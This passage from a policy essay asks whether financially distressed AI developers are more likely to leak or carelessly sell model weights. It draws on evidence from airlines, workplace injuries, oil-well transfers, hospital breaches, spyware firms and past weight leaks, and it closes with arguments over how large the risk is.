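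A buyer who pays for exclusive rights will ask who else has the files, which gives the seller a reason to keep good records and limit access. After the sale, the buyer has an investment to protect. Both incentives are weaker if the model is cheap and outdated, or if the developer has already licensed it to several companies.

Debt might even improve safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the economist Michael Jensen's argument that debt disciplines managers. A threat to a firm's survival can force it to run efficiently, and a well-run workplace may have fewer accidents. But creditors who gain power over a firm may use it to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors intervened. A lender might protect the model files it has a claim on but still cut the team that tests the model for dangerous uses.

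### Accidents at airlines

Airlines are a good test of these theories because they can't easily hide accidents and the larger ones publish accounts. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs, in the previous year. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin. The study also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign routes and the dangers of flying in Alaska.

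Rose's main result was that airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures. The result falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the link exists simply because good managers produce both profits and safety.

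The effect seemed to come mostly from smaller airlines. For them, the same rise in margin implied roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents, while large airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to prove that the two groups differed, so Rose also examined incidents (dangerous events short of an accident) at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but large airlines reported slightly more incidents in more profitable years. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so these counts partly depend on how honestly they report.

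Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, which would leave them less freedom to cut safety when profits fall. If so, inspection can prevent financial trouble from making a firm less safe. An AI developer in financial trouble would more often resemble the small airlines, since few officials inspect how it stores its weights.

Earlier studies, which covered short periods and few airlines, found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found the most accidents among those very close to their profit targets, according to BYU. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its target in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen thinks managers take more risks when a target is just within reach. If he is right, a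 developer about to miss a fundraising milestone might be more dangerous than one that has already given up.

Debt has a less certain effect than profit. *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) shows that in theory more debt could make an airline either safer or less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the study linked debt to accidents only among airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Shavell's argument and the gambling argument both predict the strongest effect at companies in this position, which includes most companies that go bankrupt.

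### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw matched American government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) relative to its assets, injuries the next year rose by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. These effects are larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries.

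Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace only with itself over time. They therefore studied events that suddenly changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. The results from all three broadly linked more cash to fewer injuries, especially among firms with more debt. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow implied an 8.4% to 11.9% lower injury rate.

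An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite for debt, with more indebted firms breaking fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that this study used a small sample and counted violations rather than injuries. A firm short of money could cut training or supervision without breaking a rule that an inspector checks. Similarly, an AI developer could keep its written security policy after the people who carried it out have left.

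### Oil wells that pass to weaker owners

The studies of airlines and workplaces cover firms that kept their assets. Oil and gas wells offer evidence on what happens when an asset moves to a less careful owner. Every well must eventually be sealed to prevent methane leaks and water pollution, and sealing one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. A company can avoid that bill by selling an old well to a small operator, which may go bankrupt before sealing it.

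In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four American states between 1992 and 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), low-earning wells were more likely to change hands and tended to go to smaller firms. Five years after a transfer, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed than idle wells that had stayed with their operator. The gap was largest when small firms sold to other small firms.

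Some of these sales made economic sense, because a small firm with lower costs can keep a poor well running. Transferred wells produced about as much as others. The sales became a problem because the buyer could leave the public with the cost.

Outdated models could also end up with financially weak owners, since they attract low bids and the bidders may have little to lose. But a model's owner, unlike a well's, faces no unavoidable clean-up bill, so sellers have less reason to look for a weak buyer. A neglected model also harms nobody until someone takes and misuses it, whereas a neglected well keeps leaking by itself.

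A change in Texas law gives the clearest evidence that limited assets cause careless behaviour. From 2001, oil and gas drillers had to buy insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based the price partly on each driller's safety record. If small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the cost of accidents, the rule should have changed their behaviour most.

After the rule took effect, violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small drillers produced less, and those with the worst records left the industry. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Under a similar rule for AI developers, insurers would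 have to judge how well a company protects its weights, which is harder than counting a driller's spills.

### Data breaches around a sale

A sale can weaken security even when neither side is short of money. Nan Clement, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, studied data breaches at hospitals that merged. The probability of a breach was 6% in the year before and the year after the merger, and 3% at other times, Healthcare Dive reports. Combining two computer systems creates weaknesses, and news of the deal may attract attackers.

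Hacking and insider misconduct, a category that includes honest mistakes, also rose before the parties signed. This is the closest parallel to the risk for weights, because it concerns computer files and because staff often know about a sale before outsiders do. A bankruptcy auction adds public notice of what is for sale, bidders who want to inspect it, and employees who may soon be out of work. But ordinary criminals can use patient records, while they may be unable to run or sell a very large model.

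### Spyware companies in trouble

Spyware makers sell governments software that secretly takes over phones and computers. Like private weights, their tools are files whose value depends on secrecy and which the wrong owner could badly misuse. Three of these companies ran into serious difficulty.

In July 2015 an intruder broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including source code and exploits for previously unknown flaws in Adobe's Flash software. Criminals added some of the exploits to their own tools within days. Distress did not cause the leak, since the company's troubles grew after it. In 2019 the Italian businessman Paolo Lezzi bought what was left, for one euro by his own account, and turned it into Memento Labs, which kept selling spyware to governments. In 2025 the security firm Kaspersky found Memento's software in attacks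 on people in Russia and Belarus, and Lezzi confirmed it was his company's.

German prosecutors suspected FinFisher, a Munich company, of supplying spyware to Turkey without an export licence. They searched its offices in 2020 and later seized money from its accounts. The company filed for insolvency in early 2022 and stopped operating. No buyer for its spyware is publicly known, and it is unclear who now holds the code.

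NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, best illustrates the worry that firms short of money will lower their standards. In November 2021, when NSO owed lenders hundreds of millions of dollars, the United States put it on the Entity List, which cut it off from much American technology. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that, as cash ran short, NSO's management had suggested selling to customers the company classed as higher risk. The American defence contractor L3Harris considered buying NSO's technology but dropped the idea in 2022 after the White House objected. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought a controlling stake.

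NSO's financial distress put it under pressure to accept riskier customers, as the theory predicts. Governments could resist that pressure because Israel licenses NSO's exports and a large American contractor could not ignore the White House. A developer selling weights to another company in the same country would face fewer legal barriers. The Memento case shows how low the price can fall, since one euro bought what remained of a company whose products governments had once paid millions for. None of the three cases is known to have ended with a liquidator selling spyware to a criminal, although such a sale might never become public.

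### Leaked and stolen weights

The best-known leaks of private or restricted weights came from developers that were not failing.

| Model | Date | How it escaped | The developer's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models | October 2022 | An intruder broke into the company's code repositories | Paying subscribers and no known distress |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Someone posted online the files that Meta had given to approved researchers | Highly profitable |
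| Mistral's Miqu | January 2024 | An employee of a customer posted a copy | Newly funded, with about €385 million raised the month before |

NovelAI, which sells subscriptions to tools that write stories and draw pictures, stayed in business after the theft. The theft came days after it launched its image generator. Hobbyists soon mixed the stolen weights into other image models, so the company could not have recalled them even if it had found the thief.

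Meta shared LLaMA with researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week after the announcement, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. No one had to break into Meta's systems, because many people outside the company already had the files. Meta had made a profit of about $23 billion the year before, so a shortage of money can't explain the leak. The company had accepted weak control over the weights to help research.

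The Miqu files appeared on Hugging Face under an unfamiliar name, and users noticed that the model behaved like Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older model and blamed an overenthusiastic employee at an early customer. Mistral had watermarked the copy. Watermarks can help a developer trace a leak but can't stop one.

No publicly known leak of model weights has come from a failing developer, and there is no public case of a failing developer selling private weights to a buyer that then misused them. Both statements hold for 2025 and 2026, although the Character.AI sale was still awaiting approval in early December.

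This record is weak evidence that the risk is low, because few developers with valuable private weights have failed. Even if each failure had a 26% chance of a leak, ten failures would still produce no leaks about 5% of the time. Leaks from failed companies are also harder to notice, because a dissolved company has no staff to look for stolen copies or complain about them.

The Meta and Mistral leaks both began with copies that the developers had given to outsiders. A failing developer would be vulnerable in the same way, and it may create more of these copies as it licenses its model for cash, shows it to bidders or releases it from escrow to customers.

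### Disagreement over the size of the risk

People who consider the risk serious stress that a single failure would be enough to cause great harm, because a model that is good at hacking could do more damage than its developer was ever worth. They can point to the small airlines and the Texas drillers, which took less care when they had less to lose. They would also say that the clean record comes from years when investors had plenty of money and most models could do little harm. On this view, rules should be made before the first bad case, because rules made afterwards could not undo the damage.

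Those who consider the risk small argue that a company with one of the best models can usually find investors or a large buyer, as Inflection and Adept did with less impressive ones. Companies that go bankrupt tend to hold weights that are old or built on public models, and open models catch up with the leaders within months. A spy agency or criminal group that wants the best weights would therefore do better to attack a successful developer. Sceptics can add that every known leak came from a successful developer, and that strict rules on sales could make rescues harder and leave more models without an owner to guard them.

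The sceptics are probably right about the typical failure. Evidence from other industries shows moderate changes in accident rates, mostly 5% to 20%, and not a general collapse of care. Their argument is weaker if a developer can fail while its model is still ahead, which could happen after a fraud, a huge legal judgment or a sudden loss of funding across the industry.

The risk depends heavily on how many failing developers have a model more dangerous than any open one, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose five developers fail each year and one in ten failures leads to a leak or a careless sale. If one failed developer in twenty has such a model, a harmful transfer would happen about once in 40 years. If investors abandoned the industry and half of the failing developers had one, it would happen about once in four years. Large, careful buyers would probably be short of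 money too, so more sellers would have to consider the remaining buyers.
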